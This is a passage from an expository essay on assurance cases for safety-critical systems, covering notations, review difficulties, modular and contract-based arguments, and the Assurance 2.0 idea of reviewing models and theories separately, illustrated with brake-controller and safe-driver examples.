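# Dividing assurance cases into separately reviewed models, theories and evidence

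## What an assurance case is and why large ones are hard to review

An assurance case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough to use. Engineers prepare one for a system such as railway signalling or an infusion pump, and someone with the power to refuse approval, often a regulator, reads it before the system goes into service. An assurance case always applies to a particular use in a particular setting, and Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra include this limit in their definition in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. A pump with a convincing case for a hospital ward might need another one for an ambulance. A case about accidents is usually called a "safety case" and one about attackers a "security case", but the method is the same.

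An older way to get approval, still in use, is to meet a list of objectives. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software, and the developer produces evidence for each. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, notes that the guidelines give no explicit reason why meeting these objectives is enough. The approach has mostly worked in aviation. When he wrote, Rushby knew of no serious airplane incident that came from faulty software, though some came from faulty requirements for the software. The approach is less dependable for a system unlike its predecessors, because the list is based on lessons from those predecessors. In an assurance case, the developers have to explain in writing why their evidence is enough.

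Several authorities now want them to. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a case from its contractors, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks for one from makers of infusion pumps, as Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, report. They also name international standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste that recommend cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) adds two newer standards, UL 4600 for self-driving vehicles and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in cars. (It counts DO-178C as well, which is hard to square with Rushby's reading.)

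### A brake controller as an example

Suppose a company builds an electronic brake controller for a car. The controller reads the position of the pedal and tells the brakes how hard to press. It has two processors, so that one can take over if the other stops. The company's argument might look like this:

- Top claim: the controller is safe enough to use in this car on public roads.
  - Braking on demand: whenever the driver presses the pedal, the car brakes.
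    - Correct software: the software commands the brake pressure that its requirements specify. Evidence: test results.
    - Handover: if one processor stops, the other takes over within 50 milliseconds. Evidence: records of trials in which engineers cut the power to one processor.
  - No unwanted braking: the car does not brake unless the driver presses the pedal. Evidence: test results again, and logs from road trials.
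  - Side-claim, complete hazards: failing to brake and braking unasked are the only dangerous things the controller can do, separately or together. Evidence: the report of the hazard analysis, in which engineers search for everything that could go wrong.

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is what somebody observed, measured or analysed. A reasoning step connects each claim to the subclaims or evidence beneath it. Each step needs a justification that explains, for example, why two subclaims, if true, make the claim above them true. The tree of claims and reasoning steps is the main argument. The assurance case also includes the test records, the hazard report, and the descriptions of the controller that the claims rely on.

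The last entry in the list is a side-claim, a condition that must hold for a reasoning step to be valid. Without it, the step to the top claim fails, even if the company has proved both other subclaims beyond doubt. For example, the controller might overheat and start a fire, which claims about pedals and brake pressure would not rule out.

Engineers can write the tree as indented text, as above, but they also widely use two graphical notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) comes from the University of York, and its current version is SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a claim is a "goal", a piece of evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" node describes how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Separate nodes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a British consultancy, and has fewer kinds of node. In GSN, engineers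 could record the completeness of the hazard list as an assumption attached to the strategy. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that in CAE, an assumption that needs explicit justification becomes a side-claim, which engineers must then support.

Rushby thinks the two notations differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows. The habits of their users differ more. CAE users may write a long justification at each reasoning step, while GSN users rely more on the diagram to convey the overall argument. He criticizes both notations for leaving some meanings undefined. In 2015, for example, practitioners were still debating what a GSN context node meant.

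### When to accept an argument

A neat diagram can still present a bad argument. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) uses two tests from logic. An argument is valid if each step establishes exactly the claim that the step above it needs. It is sound if it is valid and each step is justified well enough for a reader to accept it as true.

Suppose the company tested version 3 of the brake software, but the car ships with version 4. The diagram looks the same, with "correct software" still under "braking on demand", but the test results now support a slightly different claim from the one in the box. The argument is valid but unsound, and a reviewer would have to open the test records to find out.

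A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a reasoning step or an item of evidence may be wrong. "The pedal sensor might stick and send the same false reading to both processors" is a defeater for braking on demand. The company could answer it by fitting a second sensor and adding a claim about the pair. Other defeaters cannot be eliminated completely. For example, both processors might stop within the same second, and if the company added a third, all three might stop. If the engineers judge this rare enough, they accept the risk and record it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that such decisions be made consciously. For the case as a whole, they require developers to have considered doubts so thoroughly that no credible one remains that could change the decision to deploy.

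### Two kinds of reader

That much scrutiny is a reasonable demand on the people who build the system. Bloomfield and Rushby say developers must explore every aspect of the system and its assurance, because they have to satisfy themselves first. One safety analyst told Cheng and colleagues that, in practice, you write down an assumption and then notice that you have no evidence for it.

Evaluators decide whether to allow the system into use, or advise whoever decides. They need to understand why the system has the properties its developers claim, follow the overall argument, and then take "deep dives" into a few places. Bloomfield and Rushby do not want them to rebuild the case or check every detail. For the brake controller, an evaluator might read all six claims, see why two processors help, and then ask for the raw records of the handover trials to check whether the engineers ever cut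 the power during hard braking. If the answers are good, the evaluator gains some trust in the parts nobody probed. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend that evaluators finish with a written statement of how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they decided.

Developers can also tolerate gaps in an assurance case better than evaluators can. A developer halfway through the work can ignore a missing branch for a month, but the same gap is a serious problem for an evaluator.

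All of this depends on the evaluator being able to understand the whole argument, which is easy when it has six claims.

### What happens at five hundred nodes

The best public evidence on size comes from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Its machine protection system monitors the particle beams and diverts them into a graphite block before they can damage the machine. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes a case for this system that four engineers, three of them from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, wrote from public documents. The case has 506 nodes, or boxes in the diagram, including 146 claims, 70 items of evidence and 105 defeaters. (An earlier report on the same case, *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, gives 509 nodes.) Writing it took 91.9 workdays and 2,543 additions,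 edits and deletions, about five for every node in the finished diagram. The case covers a simplified version of the system and only one of its two main hazards.

The consultancy's engineers call this a medium-sized case. Viger and colleagues compare it with seven industrial cases that two engineers had described earlier: 14 nodes for an industrial control system, 40 and 95 for two railway systems, and 149, 257, 484 and 513 for four automotive ones. These figures come from only one consultancy and one notation, a relative of GSN with extra nodes for defeaters. Most companies keep their cases confidential. Viger and colleagues know of no other public case above 100 nodes that safety experts helped develop and the system's own specialists revised, so little is publicly known about how large the largest cases get.

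Cheng and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who rated seven difficulties and put navigating and comprehending large cases first and managing change second. Only nine people took part, two of them assessors at a US federal certifying agency, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ranking. But the experience at CERN suggests why someone would put large cases first.

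One reason is that branches depend on one another. The four engineers each took one subsystem and met regularly to look for connections. They found six places where one branch needed reasoning from another. For example, one claim was that absorbers in the beam-dumping system would safely soak up stray particles. This holds for a beam of normal density, but a different subsystem monitors the density, and its argument was in another part of the tree. A reviewer who studied only the dumping branch in depth could have confirmed that the absorbers had ample heat capacity and still missed this dependence. Early drafts also used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same transfer of information, and reviewers could not tell whether the different words meant different things.

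Assurance cases are also hard to review because they cover a wide range of subjects. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) divides assurance into four claims: the requirements match what the customer intends, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the implementation satisfies the specification. Few reviewers can judge both the evidence for the first claim, which is about how engineers drew out people's intentions, and the evidence for the last, which may be a mathematical proof about code. Even the small brake case needs reviewers who between them know hazard analysis, software testing and how redundant processors fail.

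The CERN case gives a rough idea of what reviewers without specialist knowledge miss. Five more engineers checked it for consistency and quality over two weeks, and then three senior CERN experts reviewed it. The experts agreed with all 102 doubts that the team had marked as relevant. They also found six that the team had missed or misjudged, including the possibility that the beam-monitoring system might process the beam's energy incorrectly. This was partly because the experts knew of documents the team had not found.

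Change makes all this worse, because a review can go out of date. Suppose the brake company's supplier discontinues the processor and the company fits a faster one. The handover trials no longer describe the product. The engineers rebuild the software for the new chip, so they must repeat the tests, which support two separate branches. The new chip may also fail in ways the old one could not, which reopens the side-claim about complete hazards. Every claim in the tree is now in question again. Millet and colleagues found that an edit to one node could affect the whole sub-argument around it and require the same edit in unrelated sub-arguments with a similar structure. Their tool had search and links but no sophisticated way to trace such effects. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering methods centred on assurance cases, cites a finding that practitioners manage the impact of change mostly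 by hand, sometimes with no record of what depends on what.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes the struggle to understand a system, which he thinks helps to produce good cases, from the struggle with complex documents. A remedy for the size of assurance cases should reduce the struggle with documents while preserving the struggle to understand the system, but it is not obvious that any remedy can do both.

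People disagree about how much of the brake controller's hazard analysis must be in the argument and how much can be reviewed separately. The analysis might run to hundreds of rows, one for each way a part could fail. The company could write all that reasoning into the tree, where an evaluator can follow it down from the top claim. It could divide the tree by component, as modular versions of GSN allow. Or it could leave the analysis in its own document for specialists to review, as Bloomfield and Rushby propose in Assurance 2.0. In the tree, the company would then cite the list of hazards and argue only that a competent team produced it by accepted practice. The company faces the same choice with the testing method, the two-processor design and the test records.

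## Keeping the reasoning in one argument, or dividing it by system part

If the main argument contains the whole hazard analysis, an evaluator of the brake controller doesn't need to ask for another document, but the argument tree might grow by several hundred nodes. If the company divides the tree by component, the evaluator gets several smaller trees and has to check that they fit together.

### The case for a single argument

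Engineers kept everything in one argument partly out of habit. In *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, Bates, Bate and colleagues call the usual way of producing safety cases monolithic and note that safety analysis traditionally looked at the system as a whole.

There are good reasons for the habit, though, because a reader can't challenge a premise she can't see. Suppose the hazard specialists assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once, but the software engineers know that the controller misreads the brake pedal when the driver is also pressing the accelerator. In a single tree the assumption is a node, and a software engineer who comes across it can attach a defeater. If it is in a report that only hazard specialists read, the people who know about the fault may never see it. The CERN engineers had a milder version of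 this problem when the claim about absorbers turned out to depend on the beam's density, which was in someone else's branch.

Safety is also a property of the whole system. Rushby (2002), in *Modular Certification*, points out that most certification work goes into showing that a system stays safe when something goes wrong, and that hazards can then bypass the interfaces engineers had in mind. His example is Concorde's tyres. In 2000 one burst during take-off, debris struck the wing, and fuel from a ruptured tank caught fire. Engineers who argued separately for the safety of the tyres and the fuel tanks might see no reason to connect the two.

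Rushby's *Beyond Integration* describes an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 that lost two engines, and whose crew found that the plane was critically low on fuel. Two computers monitored the fuel, and whichever seemed healthier took control of the data bus. Both had faults, and the one that took control could not send anything. The backup systems stayed off because the computers had not both reported failure. Rushby uses the incident to criticize certification by lists of objectives, but it also supports the single-argument view, because the problem lay in the rule for choosing between the computers, and a reviewer who looked at one computer at a time could easily have missed it.

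The drawback of a single argument is that somebody has to build and read all of it. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, describe an attempt to write one argument for the safe navigation of an autonomous ferry. Their team at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, concluded that this was impractical because the argument would need too many nodes with too many dependencies. The paper gives no node count, and the CERN team finished a single tree of 506 nodes, so the ferry does not establish a maximum size. Several companies also shared responsibility for the ferry and did not necessarily want to show one another all the details, which a better diagram wouldn't change.

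### Separating safety from confidence

Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed a compromise in 2011 that keeps one assurance case but splits its reasoning into two linked arguments. The safety argument explains how the system avoids or controls each hazard and gives the supporting evidence. The confidence argument gives the reasons to trust the safety argument. Wherever there could be doubt about a reasoning step, a piece of context or an item of evidence, they mark that place on the diagram with an "assurance claim point", which links to the part of the confidence argument that deals with the doubt.

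For the brake controller, the safety argument would link the claim "the other processor takes over within 50 milliseconds" directly to the trial records. A mark on that link would lead to an argument that the engineers had calibrated the timer and cut the power under realistic conditions. Readers could follow how the car stays safe without reading that argument, and turn to it if they doubted the timer.

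The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) recommends something similar, with a third strand for conformance. In one of its examples, the main argument deals with three hazards in turn. A separate module contains the argument that there are no other hazards, supported by experience with an earlier version of the system and a new analysis of the current one. The guidance treats this as a "side" argument that would distract the reader from the main one.

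In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) see no need for a special confidence argument. They hold that every reasoning step needs a stated justification, because without one nobody can tell whether the conclusion follows. If readers have grounds for confidence in the premises, the evidence and the justifications, they already have grounds for confidence in the conclusion.

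This objection is strongest for side-claims. The step to "the controller is safe enough" is invalid without the claim "these are all the hazards", even though that claim looks like a matter of confidence. If the company moves the support for the claim elsewhere, it should at least keep the claim in the safety argument, as the SCSC example does. The calibration of a timer fits better in the confidence argument. In either case, the split makes the safety argument quicker to read but doesn't reduce the total amount of reasoning or the range of expertise the reviewers need.

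### How modular GSN works

The other established approach gives each part of the system its own argument. It became attractive in aviation because avionics design changed. On older aircraft, each function, such as the autopilot, had its own computers, and a fault in one had few ways to reach another. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share computers, and engineers can add, move or replace programs during the aircraft's life.

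A single safety argument is poorly suited to a system whose programs can be rearranged. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, consider two ways to keep one. The engineers could argue for every possible arrangement, which costs too much for all but the smallest systems, or argue for one arrangement and write a new case whenever it changes, which loses the flexibility they wanted. Bate and Kelly prefer to divide the safety case along the same lines as the system.

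Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, had already extended GSN for this purpose. Suppose one computer on an aircraft runs a fuel application and a cabin-temperature application. Two of the modules might look like this:

- Fuel module
  - Public claim: the fuel application is acceptably safe.
    - Correct software: the application meets its safety requirements. Evidence: test results.
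    - Reference to the platform module: no other application can change the fuel application's memory.
  - Context: the computer operates between 10 and 30°C.
- Platform module
  - Public claim: no application can change another application's memory.
    - Evidence: analysis and tests of the memory management unit, the hardware that keeps each program within its own area of memory.
  - Context: the computer operates between 0 and 40°C.

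The engineers first decide which claims in a module are public, meaning that other modules may use them. They can keep the other claims internal, but they must list all the module's evidence and context, including assumptions and justifications, however deep in the tree. Kelly's reason is that hidden assumptions can make reuse dangerous, and he gives the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as an example.

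Next, they handle the claims a module can't support by itself. The fuel engineers need memory partitioning, the guarantee that one program can't write into another's memory, but they don't build the hardware that provides it. So they add an "away goal" to their tree. It states the claim and names the module that supports it. If they don't yet know which module will support the claim, they leave it open and list it as needing support. Modules can refer to context and evidence in other modules in the same way.

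Kelly advises engineers to write such references in terms of the result they need. If the fuel module's reference specifies memory partitioning rather than a particular memory management unit, the platform supplier can change the mechanism and still satisfy it.

The engineers then try to join the modules by matching the claims that need support in one module with the public claims of others. They also check that every reference leads to something that exists. A module may support only part of a claim, with others supporting the rest. Two modules may support each other without circular reasoning if the references go to separate branches.

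They also have to check that the context and evidence are compatible. This is easy in the example because the fuel module's temperature range lies inside the platform module's. Kelly describes two arguments, one assuming 10 to 20°C and the other 20 to 30°C, that could each be sound but cannot be combined. He considers this check easy to state but hard to carry out, because modules contain so many kinds of evidence and models. For example, one module might include an analysis that treats two devices as independent, while a system diagram in another shows that one depends on the other. Somebody has to understand both the analysis and the diagram to notice the conflict.

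Finally, the engineers write a contract between the modules, recording which modules take part, which public claim supports which need, which context and evidence they judged consistent, and which references they resolved. Anyone who later revises the fuel module can check the new version against the contract.

### What engineers review again after a change

Suppose the company rewrites the fuel application. Reviewers examine the new code and tests in the fuel module, then check the contract. If the new version still needs the same memory partitioning, works in the same temperature range and offers the same public claim, they don't need to review the platform module again.

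Kelly accepts that a change often leaves large parts of an undivided safety case untouched too. The difficulty is to justify skipping them when there are no agreed boundaries. He works through several changes, most of them for an avionics case with 14 modules:

| Change | Modules to revise or add | When the others can stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite one application, with the same interface | That application's module | The other 13, if the interface really is the same |
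| Rewrite one application so that it interacts differently with another | That application's module and the module on interactions | If the interactions module can still give the other application the same assurances |
| Add an application | A new module for it, plus the modules on configuration and interactions | The other 12, if the interactions module keeps its interface |
| Introduce a new type of hardware | The hardware module and others that deal with hardware, such as the one on communication between applications | If the new hardware supports the same guarantees as the old |
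| Change how the system manages memory | The module on interactions, and possibly both application modules and the top-level one | Possibly none |

(The second and last rows come from a smaller example with four modules.)

This is better than the brake company's position after it changed its processor, when every claim in the tree came back into question. But Kelly's results were theoretical, and nobody had yet presented them to a regulator. The conditions in the right-hand column also take work to check, and memory partitioning prevents only some kinds of interference. The new fuel software might stay within its memory boundaries but run for so long that the cabin-temperature application misses its turn on the processor. Kelly also lists shared data, timers and input devices as routes for interference. A broken unit might also "babble", flooding a data bus that the engineers connected on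 purpose.

For the same reason, Kelly wants additional modules for combinations of parts and for behaviour that appears only when parts run together, rather than claiming that a system is safe if each part has a good argument. Bates and colleagues compare two ways to organise the reasoning about interactions for a system that releases missiles and fuel tanks from an aircraft. In one, the manager, the stations and the stores each have a module that includes their interactions with the others. The other puts all the interactions in a fourth module. They say either layout might support a claim that the system is safe. With the fourth module, an evaluator can look for a dangerous combination in one place, which answers part of the worry about Concorde's tyres, but only if somebody thought of that combination.

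### When separate certification is justified

Rushby asks under what conditions an evaluator could rely on separately certified parts. The most ambitious approach would be to certify a component by itself and then use it in any airplane. He thinks this may be infeasible, because nobody can list the dangers a component poses without knowing a good deal about the airplane around it. For example, he asks how anyone could certify the software for a thrust reverser without the reverser.

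So he asks a narrower question, whether two programs can run together on the same airplane if engineers certified each one on the basis of assumptions about the other. One program might control the engine, and the other the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the airplane after landing. The reverser must not deploy in flight, and its doors must not move while the engine is producing more than idle thrust.

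Rushby finds three ways in which the engine software could endanger the reverser's. It could supply wrong thrust readings that the reverser's software depends on. It could corrupt shared memory or take up all the time on a shared processor. Or it could let the engine itself get out of control, in which case the reverser might be unsafe however good its own software is. To deal with these dangers he requires three properties:

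- Partitioning: the platform stops a faulty program from affecting others except through their specified interfaces.
- Safe function: each program controls its own equipment safely under all the faults its engineers have planned for, including specified failures of other programs.
- Controlled failure: a fault in one program doesn't set off a chain of worsening failures in others.

For controlled failure, engineers rank each program's behaviour on a scale that starts at 0 for normal operation and rises as service gets worse. If a program's internal faults and the guarantees it receives from other programs are all at level 2 or better, it must also deliver level 2 or better. If the engine software degrades from level 0 to level 2, the reverser's software can then degrade to level 2, but no further.

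There is also a logical problem, because each program's argument relies on the other's good behaviour. Write ⟨q⟩ X ⟨p⟩ for "any system that contains program X and satisfies q also satisfies p". It is tempting to reason as follows:

- ⟨p₂⟩ X₁ ⟨p₁⟩: the first program behaves well if the second does.
- ⟨p₁⟩ X₂ ⟨p₂⟩: the second program behaves well if the first does.
- Therefore, when X₁ and X₂ run together, both p₁ and p₂ hold.

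Rushby warns that naive rules like this are unsound. For example, suppose two programs each display a number copied from the other. Each will always show 0 if the other does, so both premises are true. The rule would then conclude that both always show 0, but both could show 1 forever.

Rushby avoids this problem with a rule, taken from McMillan, that takes time into account. Each program must behave well at the next moment if the other has behaved well up to now. Neither can then be the first to fail, because its failure would require an earlier failure by the other. If the copying programs both start at 0, and each copies what the other showed a moment before, they stay at 0. Rushby checked the rule for two programs with PVS, software for verifying proofs. Certification is largely about failures, but he had not yet extended the rule to failures and degraded service, which he calls the hard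 part.

In *Beyond Integration*, Rushby makes the business case for assuring components but says that compositional assurance "may not be fully achievable". Manufacturers now subcontract so much that the company assembling an airplane has less insight into its parts than before. Rushby therefore thinks that certifying only whole systems is no longer credible, though at the time the US Federal Aviation Administration certified only airplanes, engines and propellers. He is more optimistic about architectures that block unintended interactions. In one of his anecdotes, car engines and gearboxes from different plants usually took months to get working together, but took a few hours with such an architecture. He gives no comparable figure for review.

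### Contracts for the ferry

The DNV work develops this idea of assumptions and guarantees. Kelly's contract records how modules fit together, whereas McGeorge and Glomsrud's contract belongs to one component and consists of a guarantee and the assumptions under which the component provides it. The component's module argues from the assumptions to the guarantee.

Engineers write a separate module for each connection, arguing that what one component guarantees is enough to satisfy what another assumes. An example system with three components and four connections has eight modules, one for each component and connection and one for the system itself. The system's module doesn't mention the component that will meet its assumption, so if the company replaces that component, engineers review the new component and its connections and leave the argument about the system unchanged.

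The ferry's top guarantee is that it keeps a safe distance from obstacles. A motion planner chooses where to go next, assuming that it receives data on every obstacle. A situational-awareness component supplies the data, based on assumptions about which obstacles are likely in that location and how they behave. McGeorge and Glomsrud have reviewers ask whether each component's guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. Reviewers also ask, for each connection, whether the supplying component's guarantee could be true while the dependent component's assumption was false. For example, if the engineers expected only boats on the route and swimmers started to cross it, the awareness component might meet its contract and still leave the planner without the data it needs.

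This let the team concentrate on the autonomous functions, where they were least certain. The system that holds the ferry in position has its own power supply, thrusters and controls, but it had already been assured and had a good record, so the team could treat it as a single component and skip its internals.

The contracts don't show that anyone has thought of every assumption. McGeorge and Glomsrud say that identifying them all takes knowledge of the technology that emerges only from the full assurance of the system. They also want risk assessors to work from models of how the parts control one another, because some failures would be very hard to find from the contracts alone. One team found the method workable for the ferry, but the paper doesn't compare review times or give the number of faults that reviewers found or missed with each approach.

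### Why adoption has been slow

After Kelly's 2001 report, the Industrial Avionics Working Group developed modular cases further and showed how companies could use them on real systems. Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020) report in *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel(SACM)* that industry has still been slow to adopt them. They examine whether SACM, a standard format for assurance cases with built-in packages and interfaces, could remove some of the obstacles.

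Denney and Pai (2022) find in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* that existing tools offer little or no automation for dividing arguments into modules, which is one obstacle to doing so. They have also worked on a formal theory of modular GSN, because the standard's rules for modules were ambiguous and a tool needs exact ones. The theory specifies, for example, which modules may refer to claims in which others. Letting a module refer to claims in its neighbours' inner modules might be convenient, but it would lose some of the benefit of having boundaries. With such rules, a tool can catch a reference that breaks the boundaries, but an engineer would still have to judge whether two analyses describe the same system.

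Specialists may also find the method hard to learn. McGeorge and Glomsrud make this criticism of earlier templates for contract-based cases, which required users to know both contract theory and the advanced parts of GSN. In their own version, a few people who know the theory lay out the modules, and the specialists receive a simple template with the assumptions at the bottom and the guarantee at the top.

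The regulator also has to cooperate. If it insists on reviewing the whole case afresh after every change, the company pays for the interfaces and contracts but saves little. Kelly wrote in 2001 that certifiers would have to give explicit credit for contracts that still hold.

### The same defence in every module

A company with good tools and a willing regulator would still have to decide how to handle reasoning that belongs to no particular part. The fuel and platform modules both cite test results, and the cabin-temperature module would too. In each module, the authors have to explain why this kind of testing supports this kind of claim, how much testing is enough, and how they know that a reported pass is correct.

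The same applies to fault tolerance. In an example from Bate and Kelly, engineers can support a claim about timing either by using highly dependable components or by using less dependable ones with a mechanism that detects and handles errors. The second option leads to an argument about health monitoring, the software that looks for unexpected behaviour. Ten applications that used this option might need ten such arguments.

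If the authors write out the defence of a testing method in every module that uses it, evaluators have to read each copy and watch for small differences that might matter. A testing specialist has to search the whole case for the parts she can judge. If somebody discovers a flaw in the method, the engineers have to track down every copy of the argument for it. The interfaces between modules won't necessarily help, because the fuel module and the cabin-temperature module may have no connection except that they used the same method.

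Modular GSN allows modules about subjects other than system parts. Kelly sketches one that translates assurance levels from the civil aviation guidelines into the levels a British defence standard requires, and he expects engineers to reuse it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests a separate module for the argument that an analysis technique is suitable. But following the system's architecture wouldn't lead engineers to create such modules, because subjects such as testing are not components of the system.

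McGeorge and Glomsrud divide the case into modules by system part and also, borrowing an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby, keep the details of established methods out of the modules. Whoever writes a module then cites the method and its results, and explains why it was acceptable to use the method there.

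## Moving specialist subjects out of the argument

If ten modules need the same defence of a testing method, it makes sense to write the defence once, in a separate document, and refer to it from each module. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this idea to most specialist subjects in an approach they call Assurance 2.0. Specialists develop and review their own material, and whoever writes the main argument selects this material and connects it to claims about the system.

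Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, introduce the idea with a small argument about testing. A company wants to claim that its test process is sound, and it has three subclaims: the test oracle (the means of deciding whether a result is correct) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software that will go into service. The argument also includes a side-claim that nothing else could make the process unsound.

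Whoever writes this step is inventing a theory of sound testing in the middle of a case about something else. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to develop such theories "explicitly and separately", so that others can review, validate and reuse them. The diagram might look much the same afterwards, though they expect it would have several more subclaims. People who try to list everything that can go wrong with a test campaign will probably think of more than three things.

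### Which subjects to delegate

The May 2024 revision of *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* applies this advice about testing more broadly, so that any single topic with "its own methods, knowledge, notations and documentation" is a candidate for treatment outside the argument. Hazard analysis clearly qualifies, because engineers have standard techniques for it and record the results in specialised tables. The connection between Concorde's tyres and its fuel tanks would be a poor candidate, because it involves two subjects and does not fall within either.

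Bloomfield and Rushby would delegate four kinds of component:

- Models: descriptions of the system or its surroundings from one point of view and at one level of detail. For the brake controller, these include the requirements, the circuit diagram and the source code.
- Design theories: accounts of why a way of building systems works, such as how a second processor protects against the failure of the first.
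- Review theories: accounts of what a way of checking systems can establish, such as what it means for software to pass a certain kind of test.
- Evidence assembly: the work of producing, checking and combining observations, such as turning thousands of test results into one statement about the software.

All four remain part of the assurance case, and somebody still has to assess them. Two reasons to take them out of the argument are its size and the range of expertise that a case demands. Bloomfield and Rushby mention radiation therapy and the explosive bolts on spacecraft as possible subjects. Specialists in these fields already have ways to present and criticize their work, and a tree of claims may be a poor substitute. Much of the knowledge also exists before anyone starts the case, so the people writing it only need to choose the right piece.

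### The five permitted steps

With the specialist reasoning elsewhere, the main argument can be quite uniform. Assurance 2.0 permits only five kinds of reasoning step. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *CLARISSA*, a 2023 paper about software tools for the approach, give a short definition of each. Applied to the brake controller, the steps might look like this:

- Concretion supports a general claim with a more precise one. To show that the controller hands over quickly, the company argues that it hands over within 50 milliseconds.
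- Substitution supports a claim about one model or property with a claim about another. The company shows that the source code meets its requirements and concludes that the compiled program meets them too.
- Decomposition divides a claim over a list, for example of hazards, components or periods of time. The company argues about failing to brake and braking unasked separately.
- Calculation derives one value from others. If the controller detects a dead processor within 20 milliseconds and switches to the other within a further 30, it hands over within 50.
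- Evidence incorporation connects evidence to a claim about what it is. The trial records support the claim that engineers cut the power 200 times and saw a handover within 50 milliseconds each time.

In a typical assurance case, concretion steps near the top make the claims precise. Substitution steps then lead down from abstract models to detailed ones, and evidence supports the lowest claims. Decomposition and calculation steps can come anywhere.

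The claim about 200 trials is a measured claim, because it states what the evidence is. The company needs a useful claim, that the controller will hand over within 50 milliseconds whenever a processor stops in service. It moves from the first claim to the second by a substitution step, and justifies that step by citing a theory of what such trials can show. Most theories enter the argument this way.

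Every step also has to meet a logical standard. The side-claim and the subclaims together must entail the parent claim, so that if they are all true, the parent claim cannot be false. Write S for the side-claim, C₁ to Cₙ for the subclaims and P for the parent. The rule is

S → ((C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) → P),

where → means "implies" and ∧ means "and". This is equivalent to

(S ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) → P.

In the first form, the side-claim is a condition for using the step. The second form shows that, logically, it is just another subclaim. For the calculation above, S could be "nothing else adds a delay between detection and switching". For the substitution, it could be "the compiler preserves the program's behaviour".

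Assurance cases have often relied on subclaims that strongly suggest the parent claim but don't prove it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a step always contains an unstated doubt, since otherwise the subclaims would entail the parent. They tolerate these steps while a case is being developed. In a finished case, they want developers to find the missing claim, or at least to identify the doubt so that reviewers can consider it.

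Even with the rule, the top claim remains uncertain because the brake company can't prove that it has found every hazard. But the rule puts that uncertainty in a side-claim that a reviewer can read and challenge.

Five kinds of step are enough only because the difficult reasoning happens outside the argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat a claim such as "source code x satisfies specification y" as a single unit, supported by evidence of formal verification. That verification might involve a proof thousands of lines long. Writing the proof into the tree would require a much richer logic, and few evaluators could follow the result.

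### Is Tim a safe driver?

Holloway (2020), in *Understanding Assurance Cases*, a tutorial he originally gave to staff of NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, provides an example that shows what delegation changes. Jon, a teenager, asks his dad whether his friend Tim may drive him to the game. The dad wants an assurance case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. As Bloomfield and Rushby retell it, the argument has four main topics:

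1. Tim has met all the legal requirements for driving.
2. He has not been in an accident.
3. He has a reputation for driving safely.
4. Nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive less safely than usual.

These seem reasonable, but the dad might wonder whether they are the most important topics and whether they are enough. A clean record means little if Tim passed his driving test last month. To settle such doubts, the author needs accident statistics, a list of risk factors and some discussion of how young men drive. Holloway puts some of this material into the argument, though he was showing how assurance cases work, not recommending this layout. Bloomfield and Rushby think all of it would overwhelm the argument.

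They would have specialists write a separate theory of driving safety among young men. Its conclusion might be that a young man with certain observable properties, possibly Holloway's four, is a safe driver. The main argument would then use the theory to justify a substitution step from "Tim has these properties" to "Tim is a safe driver".

Neither version comes with a node count, so this example uses made-up numbers to show how the reading is divided. Suppose explaining and defending the choice of topics takes 30 nodes.

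If everything is in one argument, the dad reads 40 nodes. Nine are about Tim: the top claim, the four topics and an item of evidence for each. The other 31 are about young drivers in general, namely the claim that the four topics are enough and the 30 nodes that support it.

With a separate theory, the dad reads 13 nodes: the original nine about Tim, two side-claims, and an item of evidence for each side-claim. The side-claims are that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim and this trip. A road-safety researcher reads the 31 general nodes without needing to know anything about Tim.

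The dad's share has fallen by two-thirds, but the total has risen from 40 to 44 nodes. He now depends on the researcher for 31 nodes that he used to read himself. He could have skipped those nodes in the single argument too, but he would have had no particular reason to think that anybody competent had checked them, and he would have had to work out which ones were safe to skip.

The dad may also want to know about Tim's car and the dangers of the route, and Bloomfield and Rushby would delegate these too. They point out that someone could treat the four topics as the hazards of young male drivers. A hazard analysis would then produce the list, and the argument would use it as evidence instead of citing a theory. The choice between a theory and evidence therefore depends partly on how the argument's writers see the subject, but the detail stays outside the argument either way.

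### What the main argument must still show

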